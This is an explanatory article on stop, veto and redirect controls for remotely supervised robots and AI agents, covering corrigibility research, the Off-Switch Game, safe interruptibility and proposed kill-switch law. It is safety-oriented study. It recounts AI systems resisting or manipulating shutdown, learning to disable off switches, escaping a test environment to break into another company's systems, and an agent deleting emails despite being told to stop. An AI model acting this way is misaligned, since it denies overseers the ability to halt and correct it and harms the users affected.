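# Human veto and stop controls for autonomous systems directed from a distance

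## Who can approve, redirect or stop a machine at a distance

In remote supervision, a person watches a machine from another place and can influence what it does. Delivery robots, robotaxis, drones, undersea vehicles and some software agents work this way. The person's choice of what to do next will sometimes differ from the machine's, so the system's designers have to decide in advance which one prevails.

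Suppose a delivery robot has reached the kerb of a two-lane street while a person in another city watches through its cameras. On some trips, the robot's sensors detect a cyclist behind a parked van, but the video shows only the van. On others, the person knows from a city alert that a fire engine is coming, but the robot can't access the alert.

The operator is a person, usually remote, who supervises an autonomous system and may approve, redirect or stop it. The local agent carries out the action on the spot. It is normally an autonomous system, but in some aviation cases it is a crew.

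Delivery robots already operate on pavements. The City of Boston describes them as small ground vehicles, often resembling coolers on wheels, that usually either drive themselves or are steered by a remote operator watching through their cameras. In Chicago, people monitor the robots and can step in when problems arise, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Remote operators are shifting from driving the robots towards monitoring them. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that the manufacturer Coco Robotics was launching a model that drives itself instead of relying on remote human drivers. It can reach 13 miles per hour on streets and in bike lanes.

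An operator may hold any of four powers over the robot at the kerb:

- Approve: the robot proposes to cross and stays where it is until the operator says yes.
- Veto: the operator blocks the crossing that the robot has proposed, but cannot choose another action in its place.
- Redirect: the operator gives guidance, meaning an instruction or answer about what the robot should do next, such as "use the crossing one block north".
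- Stop: the operator orders the robot to cease acting, even halfway across the road. Such an order is a stop command.

Stopping the robot and redirecting it are different powers with different requirements. To redirect it, the operator must know of a better action, which may require a map, a view of the next street and some idea of what the robot can do. To stop it, she only needs to see that the current action is going wrong. Redirecting also relies on the robot's perception and planning software, which may be the part at fault, whereas a designer can let a stop command cut power to the wheels directly.

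The two orders also differ in where they leave the robot. Guidance sends it on its way somewhere, while a stop command halts it wherever it is. A stopped robot is in a safe state if being stopped causes no further harm, which is true at the kerb but not in the middle of a traffic lane.

Military analysts also distinguish steering from stopping. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wrote that when a weapon that needs human authorisation begins to fail, its controller can either modify its operation or halt the engagement. An operator may have one of these powers without the other. Someone with only an emergency stop button cannot steer a robot, and a dispatcher who edits its routes once an hour cannot stop it in time to matter.

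### What happens if the person says nothing

Three common terms describe how closely a person is involved in a machine's actions: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a statement by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes them by whether the machine waits for the person or proceeds when the person says nothing.

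With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, so a robot at a kerb stays there until its operator approves the crossing. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, so the robot crosses unless the operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, the robot crosses and the operator has no means of intervening. Scharre's everyday example is the thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out how it behaved on coming home.

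An operator's silence is often unintentional, since they may be looking at another robot or the connection may have dropped. A system that waits for approval is then delayed, while one that acts unless halted proceeds as if the operator had consented. Waiting for approval also has drawbacks, because deliveries such as groceries arrive late and a person who must answer many prompts may start approving them by habit.

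Letting a machine act unless someone halts it becomes riskier as the machine moves faster. Scharre pointed out that an operator's correction lags behind the failure, because the signal takes time to travel and the operator needs time to understand the problem and choose a remedy. A robot moving at 13 miles per hour covers nearly 6 metres every second, so a total delay of two seconds would let it travel about 12 metres, more than the width of most two-lane streets.

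The terms describe the human's relationship to the machine, not how clever the machine is. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) gave the example of a landmine and a toaster, which both work by very simple switches and leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them going. They also held that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one names the task. The delivery robot could easily fall under all three terms on a single trip, with the human out of the loop when it swerves round a lamp post, on the loop along an empty pavement, and in the loop at every crossing.

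Writers define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on military command systems, say a user is in the loop when she has complete control to start or stop the automation, and on the loop when she controls only its planning. Their on-the-loop operator could redirect the robot but not stop it, whereas in the CNAS wording the on-the-loop operator can stop it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, uses the phrases more loosely, with "in" meaning direct human involvement and "on" meaning oversight of a process that otherwise runs by itself. When a system is said to keep a human "on the loop", it is therefore useful to check what the system does if that human gives no input.

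### Levels of automation

Engineers had begun to grade these arrangements long before delivery robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and of their mechanical arms and sensors. A fully autonomous machine was out of reach for such work at the time, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, so the two engineers set out the possibilities between full manual control and full automation. Their table filled three pages. Later writers mostly reproduce a condensed list of ten levels, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a version that Sheridan published in 1992. Four of the ten levels, in paraphrase, are these:

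- Level 1: the computer gives no help and the person does everything.
- Level 5: the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
- Level 10: the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

If the robot receives no reply from the operator, even because the connection has dropped, it stays at the kerb at level 5 but counts down and goes at level 6. The operator's screen might look almost the same at both levels.

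The original table split each level into functions for requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it, but it included no function for stopping the action. Johnson and colleagues noticed this gap at level 6, where the description has the computer informing the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The scale therefore makes it hard to distinguish a veto at the kerb from a stop command in mid-road.

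Johnson and colleagues had other complaints. The numbers imply that autonomy rises steadily, but a machine that only fetches the options may hold more power than the person who picks among them, if that person has no other way of knowing what the options are. A robot that shows its operator two routes out of five, for example, has already made much of the choice. Sheridan and Verplank had also limited their table to a "single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked afterwards that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had rejected the idea of levels altogether by 2012.

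The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objected to placing human control and machine autonomy at opposite ends of a single line. He proposed measuring the degree of automation and the degree of human control separately, and argued that designers should seek a high degree of both. For example, the delivery robot can be automated enough to find its own way across a city and still halt as soon as its operator tells it to.

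Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapted the levels of vehicle autonomy to artificial teammates in general, with six levels from 0 to 5. Her example of level 4 is a warehouse robot that manages inventory inside a fenced site, where supervisors may override or redirect it. A companion scale in the same paper describes how an agent at each level might justifiably disobey, and there the level 4 warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosive material away from a fire. Level 4 therefore includes both a robot that stays within its limits and one that overrides them, so the level of autonomy does not determine whether the machine or its operator prevails when they disagree.

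### Four rules for a disagreement

The operator and the delivery robot can disagree about crossing in two ways. Either she wants it to cross and it would wait, or she wants it to wait and it would cross. A rule for settling these disagreements must specify whether the robot crosses or waits in each case, so there are four possible rules if the outcome depends only on what the operator wants and what the robot would otherwise do.

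| Rule | Operator: go. Robot: hold. | Operator: hold. Robot: go. | The robot crosses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides | Crosses | Waits | the operator wants it |
| The local agent decides | Waits | Crosses | the robot's own judgement favours it |
| Either may stop | Waits | Waits | both favour it |
| Either may start | Crosses | Crosses | at least one favours it |

Advocates of human-centred automation support the rule that the operator decides. As Inagaki states their principle, the human must remain the final authority. Alignment researchers who want AI systems to accept correction and shutdown also support this rule. Robotaxi companies leave the decision to the local agent when they treat a remote worker's answer as advice that the car may reject. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) use a mathematical model of a guide dog and its handler to argue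 for the rule that either the operator or the local agent may stop the machine.

In that model, the handler proposes a move and the dog can only obey or disobey. If it disobeys, the pair stay where they are. Hornig and Mirsky observe that the dog makes the final decision on whether they move, even though the model calls it the follower. The dog cannot choose a move itself, so its power is a veto. A local agent's veto over the operator's guidance is a local refusal.

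The table also shows that a design can have the robot obey every order to stop and still let it decline some orders to go. The operator's stop command always prevails under "the operator decides" and "either may stop". The robot may refuse guidance under "the local agent decides" and "either may stop", so "either may stop" allows both. The operator and the robot then conflict only over whether she can make it move against its own assessment and whether it can keep moving against hers.

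Letting either party start a movement is reckless at a kerb, but it can make sense when standing still is dangerous. Mirsky describes a guide dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle in the road without being ordered to. A robot stalled in a traffic lane is in a similar position, and a rule that makes waiting easy can do harm there.

A designer can also make the rule depend on more than what each party wants. For example, the robot might wait for the operator's decision and abide by it when it is unsure, but act on its own judgement when it is confident. Inagaki doubted that general principles could settle who should have authority, and called for mathematical models, simulations and experiments. The camps disagree on three questions.

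The robot and the operator may each have private information, meaning a fact relevant to the decision that the other lacks. The robot should be able to refuse guidance because it may know about the cyclist behind the van, and the operator should be able to overrule it because the operator may know about the fire engine. The robot can also be too cautious. If it mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child and will not cross an empty street, it has made a false refusal, which is a local refusal of guidance that was in fact safe.

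An operator's power to stop a robot remotely protects a cyclist only if the operator sees the danger while the robot still has room to stop. Much of the case for having people watch and step in depends on how reliably they notice danger in time, as does much of the case for making the machine wait for approval.

For a robot to stop safely, the command has to reach it and take effect, and the robot has to come to rest somewhere harmless. Distance makes this harder. CNAS noted that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire on their own under human supervision, and that the supervisors had physical access to the equipment. If the software failed to respond to a stop command, they could disable the weapon by hand. The operator of the delivery robot is in another city and can stop it only through the connection.

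## The case for a stop command that is always obeyed

Under the strictest rule for a stop command, the machine obeys every time, whatever its own assessment of the situation. The operator does not have to give a reason, and the machine must stop even if the operator is wrong. The rule covers only stopping, so the machine may still refuse guidance.

A needless stop usually does little harm. If an operator halts a delivery robot because she has mistaken a shadow for a child, she can restart it and the groceries arrive a few minutes late. If the child is real and the robot carries on, nobody can undo the result. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 100, and let q be the probability that carrying on ends in a collision. Carrying on then does 100q units of harm on average and stopping does 1 − q, so stopping is less harmful whenever q is above 1/101, or about 1 per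 cent. On these figures, an operator whose alarms are false nine times out of ten is still right to stop the robot each time. This calculation assumes that the robot halts in a safe state.

The robot's confidence is weak evidence against the operator's order. The robot may estimate a 99 per cent chance that the road is clear, but that estimate comes from the same sensors and software that may be at fault. A camera smeared with mud can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. If the robot may overrule a stop command whenever it is confident enough, it will keep going when it is confident but wrong. A stop command matters most in that situation, because a robot with low confidence might have stopped anyway.

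### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

In AI research, the argument goes back largely to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. A corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

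Soares and his co-authors expected most capable systems to lack these properties unless somebody designed them in. Whatever score an agent maximises, it will usually score more if it keeps running, so a shutdown counts as a loss. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down.

To study the difficulty on a small scale, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button and listed what its scoring rule, or utility function, would have to achieve:

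1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

A simple design gives the agent its normal score until somebody presses the button, and a fixed score c for shutting down after that. Choosing c is difficult. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the operator will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can also cover its camera, which reduces its work by 1 unit but lowers the chance of a press to 0.1.

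- Leaving the camera alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c.
- Covering it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c.

The agent does better by covering the camera whenever c is below 7.75. A high c instead gives it a reason to get the button pressed. If the agent can swerve alarmingly, again at a loss of 1, and so raise the chance of a press to 0.9, swerving is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. That beats good behaviour once c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist whenever the agent has manipulative options of this kind, and they warned that an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. As the loss from manipulation shrinks, the safe range for c narrows towards a single value, which is the value the agent would have got by carrying on.

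Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a way to set that value automatically, called utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a correction equal to the utility it expected without the press minus the utility it expected from shutting down. The agent then gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

The paper shows that one version of the idea fails in a simple case. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 rather than 5, so the agent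 builds it and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

Indifference also fails the fourth requirement. An agent writing control software for heavy building machinery would not make the machines halt on a shutdown command if doing so were even slightly inconvenient, because the correction makes up for any penalty the agent would suffer after the operator presses the button. The button would then stop the agent but leave the cranes moving.

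Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved corrigibility. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still treated it as an open problem. The paper noted that goals that extend only one step ahead are often corrigible but reduce performance.

None of this rules out a stop control on a delivery robot. Simple machines are easy to program to halt when somebody presses a button, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged, and a relay that cuts power to the wheels works whatever the planning software is designed to maximise. They worried instead about systems that could disable the relay or persuade the operator not to use it. They thought barriers were insufficient for such systems, and that it was unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot."

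### The Off-Switch Game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, one robot aims to do what is best for one human but is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. She knows the action's value but cannot write down all her preferences for the robot.

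The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a human who always judges correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
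|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring beats acting by 4, the average loss the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. They compared this to getting free information, which cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it well.

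The benefit comes entirely from the link between her choice and the value of the action. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, as it might be in a lightning storm, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the judge errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 = 6 − 6e. She lets a bad one through with probability e, which contributes 0.4 × e × (−10) = −4e. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10e, or 5 at an error rate of 0.1. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4.

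The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. With these payoffs, if the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better when e, the human's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good would defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

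Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a robot should sometimes withhold the switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off button. They also worked out the case in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring, Δ, is then

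Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here, E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission tracks the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices follow the stakes, and less valuable when the robot expects the action to matter a great deal and she is likely to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

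The formula gives the robot a reason to defer, but an unconditional stop requires it to defer every time. The p in the calculation is the robot's own estimate. Suppose the robot puts p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the operator errs one time in ten. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. The true values are 2 and 5. Overconfidence alone led the robot to bypass an operator who would have more than doubled the average result.

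Designers cannot solve this problem by making the robot uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but they also showed that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants does less useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. With an unconditional stop, the robot can plan with whatever confidence its evidence supports and still halt when told.

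### What the game takes for granted

The result depends on the robot in the game having no goal other than to benefit the human, which makes her decision to switch it off useful information. A robot with a badly specified goal may have no use for that information.

Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the Off-Switch Game. In these games, a machine learns a person's preferences by watching and interacting with her. Carey argued that a first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people should be able to redirect it despite them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, summarised the alternative in its announcement *New paper*, saying that shutdown should depend on something like one small verified module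 rather than on the correctness of the machine's entire set of beliefs and goals. Engineers can check a small module much more thoroughly than a whole system.

The game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth and that the robot has no relevant information she lacks. The results differ when the robot does have such information, for example when it can see a cyclist hidden from her camera.

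The original game also assumes that answering the robot's questions takes none of the human's time or attention. If each question takes time and attention worth k units, deferring to a perfect judge in the example above is worth 6 − k, and the robot does better to act without asking once k exceeds 4. With a judge who errs one time in ten, the limit falls to 3.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, examined the effect of having to answer a robot's questions over many rounds. They imagined a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. They argued, without a formal proof, that the best strategy for such a robot is sometimes to act without asking, even when it is uncertain about the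 action. This makes the robot incorrigible by the original game's definition, but it would still shut off if explicitly told to. The burden of answering questions is therefore a reason to stop requiring approval for each action, but not to give up the power to stop the robot.

Repeated play raised another problem. Freedman and Gleave considered a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut off, there are still 99 rounds left, so the robot does better to stay on, do nothing for a round and then propose the other action. They fixed this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which blocks the proposal without ordering a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that no other action is worth staying on for. In effect, she has a veto as well as a stop command, so the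 robot no longer has to guess which one she means.

The repair depends on the operator using the two answers correctly. Freedman and Gleave expected people to make more mistakes as plans grow longer and harder to evaluate, which would make a robot that weighs its operator's reliability more willing to disregard a shutdown order. They were somewhat reassured that the robots that disregarded shutdown orders mostly paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that had prompted the order.

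### How stopping a machine can teach it the wrong lesson

A robot that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could reach the switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

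In their remedy, the designer has the interruption temporarily take over the robot's choice of action, instead of treating it as an event in the robot's world, like rain. Whether the robot then learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule.

Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a running estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward r just received plus the value of what comes next, which they discount by a factor γ:

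- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best action available next).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action actually taken next).

If the operator forces the robot to halt just after it goes outside, Sarsa counts the halt as the robot's next action, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best next action instead, so the halt does not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, in the long run, Q-learning behaves as if it will never be interrupted again, and that ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change fixes Sarsa by having the update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, instead of the forced one, whenever the operator interrupts.

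The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and constant interruptions could prevent that if the stop always worked. Orseau and Armstrong therefore made the stop take effect only with some probability when somebody presses the button, and raised that probability towards 1 as training continues. This may be tolerable in a simulator, but hardly on a public street. They also left open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way, and named policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case.

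Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so their robot should learn nothing from an interruption. The Off-Switch Game, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes that the robot may be wrong about what people want, so an interruption is valuable evidence. A designer who is unsure about the reward would want the robot to learn that a stopped action may have been bad, without learning to avoid the person who stopped it.

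### Stop controls in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already provides for a stop control in high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of some products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

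Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The article adds a stricter check for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them holds a veto. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate. If two people each err one time in ten, independently of each other, both will confirm a false match 1 per cent of the time, but at least one will reject a true match 19 per cent of the time. The check therefore suits decisions where a wrongful arrest is worse than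 a missed identification.

In the United States, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the duty on AI companies. It would apply to those that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that they offer to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's list of such incidents includes:

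- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey the order while contesting it. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. A federal appeals court could review the order later. Defying an emergency order could carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The bill thus applies to companies much the same rule that Soares and colleagues wanted for machines, except that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

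The bill does not count events during structured testing as covered incidents. That exclusion could matter, because the bill arrived just after OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill defines one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue over whether a test still qualifies once the model has left that environment.

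The bill's sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, presented it in Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) as a safeguard against systems that can cause catastrophic harm. They introduced it in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. At the end of August, the page *AI Kill Switch Act* on the legislative tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as in committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

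### Whether a universal switch could exist

Critics doubt that a legal duty to have a switch would produce one that works in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", in which companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. The article also reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That charge seems inconsistent with the bill's drafting date of 13 July, the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

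The technical objection is more serious. A company can stop a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop a copy that somebody has downloaded or stolen and is running elsewhere. Stopping the model also does not stop what it has already started, such as a program running on another company's computers. And if a single switch could stop every system, an attacker who gained control of it, such as a hostile state, might disable a rival's hospitals and delivery fleets all at once.

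Systems can always obey a stop command without all sharing a single switch. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explains that under the bill, each company would build its own controls and carry out a stop order itself. There would be no button in a government building, and officials would have no direct access to developers' servers. An attacker would therefore have to breach the companies one by one or forge an order that they believed.

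A system can always obey stop commands and still accept them only from authorized senders. Orseau and Armstrong wanted their agents to be interruptible only in ways the designers specify, for example by a digitally signed message. A delivery robot could verify such a signature before it halts. This check establishes who sent the command without letting the robot judge whether the command is wise.

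Even a genuine order can do damage if many services depend on the system it stops. The American bill would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. They would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions also partly answer the objection that the switch could be captured, since a false stop does less harm when a backup is ready. An order to the developer would still not stop copies outside the company's control.

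## Approving each action or watching and stepping in

A stop command protects people only if someone gives it in time. The operator may catch a bad action before it starts, because the machine has to ask her permission, or while it is happening, because she is watching.

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, management by consent means that the machine acts only if the operator agrees, while management by exception means that it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of drone research, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) placed consent at levels 4 and 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and exception at level 6. The terms roughly match "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", except that a person on the loop may also be able to halt an action that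 has already begun.

### The case for approving each action

When each action needs approval, someone has to make a decision before the system can do irreversible harm. If the operator is looking at another screen, the robot waits instead of driving into the road, so she doesn't have to react quickly. This matters most for actions that can't usefully be stopped partway, such as sending an email or transferring money, because someone who is only watching may object a second later, when it is too late.

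In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system would fire unless its operators vetoed the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. Requiring an operator's approval before each launch might not have saved the aircraft, since laboratory studies have found that people often approve an unreliable computer's recommendations.

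This tendency to accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it is called automation bias. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, looked for it in an experiment with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three of them worked under management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each step. Occasionally a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to stop the attack.

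Those three people answered questions about the current situation better than anyone else, probably because they had less to do. Yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than the people at the two intermediate levels of automation. With so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant, and the people who did everything by hand also made more of these errors. Cummings and Mitchell still advised against management by exception where a mistaken action could do serious harm, such as releasing a weapon, and thought higher automation more suitable for reconnaissance.

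Some direct evidence suggests that consent works better with a small number of machines. In simulations by Ruff and colleagues in 2002, people who controlled up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best when the automation needed their approval. Cummings and Mitchell noted that a second experiment by the same group found no difference.

### The case for watching

Each approval takes time, so the operator's workload grows with the number of machines. Suppose each delivery robot asks a question every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to answer. Six robots would take up all her time, and with a seventh the queue would grow without limit. In practice she would fall behind sooner, because questions arrive in clumps.

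In a review of nine simulation studies, Cummings and colleagues found that one person could handle four or five vehicles when the automation needed consent for mission decisions. One person could handle 8 to 12 only under management by exception, where the automation acts unless the person steps in. These figures are rough because the reviewers had to assign the levels of automation afterwards and the tasks differed greatly. The 12 vehicles, for example, were cruise missiles that largely flew themselves. In a separate model of drone missions that penalized missed targets and delays, the best number was two to four.

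Watching can also leave the operator more attention for unusual events. Someone who answers 200 routine questions an hour has little time to wonder why one robot has been circling the same block. Waiting for consent is also the wrong default when delay is dangerous. Cummings and colleagues gave the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor close to a critical state, where the computer should act unless somebody objects.

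Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI agents, makes the same case about software. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

### How much time a watcher has

Whether an operator is in a position to intervene depends partly on arithmetic. From the moment a danger becomes visible to the machine's cameras, she has to notice it, decide what to do and send the command, and the machine has to halt. The watcher can prevent the harm only if

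t(notice) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(halt) < t(harm).

Here, t(harm) is the time until the damage happens, and t(transmit) includes the delay in both directions, since the video has to reach the operator before her command can go back. Under management by consent, she does not face this time limit, because the action does not begin until she answers.

In this example, a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second. The robotaxi company Waymo puts the median one-way delay between its cars and its US operations centres at about 150 milliseconds. We assume that a person already looking at the right screen needs 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and press the button, and that the car then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second.

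| Stage | Time (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Operator notices and decides | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| Stop command reaches the car | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Car brakes to a halt | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| Total | 3.7 | 36.9 |

If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car reaches her before it begins to brake. The operator can prevent a collision only if the hazard becomes visible at least 37 metres away.

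A faster connection would help very little, since transmission accounts for only 4 of the 37 metres. Waymo gives a median delay of 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad, which adds another 2.7 metres. Senator Markey's office questioned seven US operators of autonomous vehicles in 2026 and reported that delays varied between companies and that each seemed to be deciding for itself how much delay was unsafe.

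An operator with several cars reacts much later. Suppose she watches ten cars, looking at each for two seconds in turn. If a danger appears at a random moment, she takes about 8 seconds on average to look at the right screen, and the car travels about 108 metres in that time. She can therefore supervise many more machines by watching than she can save from a sudden collision. Waymo's remote staff answer questions the cars send but do not monitor them continuously, so the car itself has to avoid a child in the road.

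People can take far longer than 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, even when they are sitting at the controls. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review for the US Air Force, describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered the wrong radio beacon into the flight computer and took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned far off course while descending among mountains.

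Slow harms give a watcher much more time to step in. If a delivery robot sets off for the wrong address, its operator has several minutes to correct it. Software agents can cause both slow and fast harms. An agent may spend half an hour building the wrong feature, and the user can interrupt it at any point, or it may erase a folder in a fraction of a second. In February 2026, an agent kept deleting a user's emails while she was telling it to stop.

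### When consent breaks down

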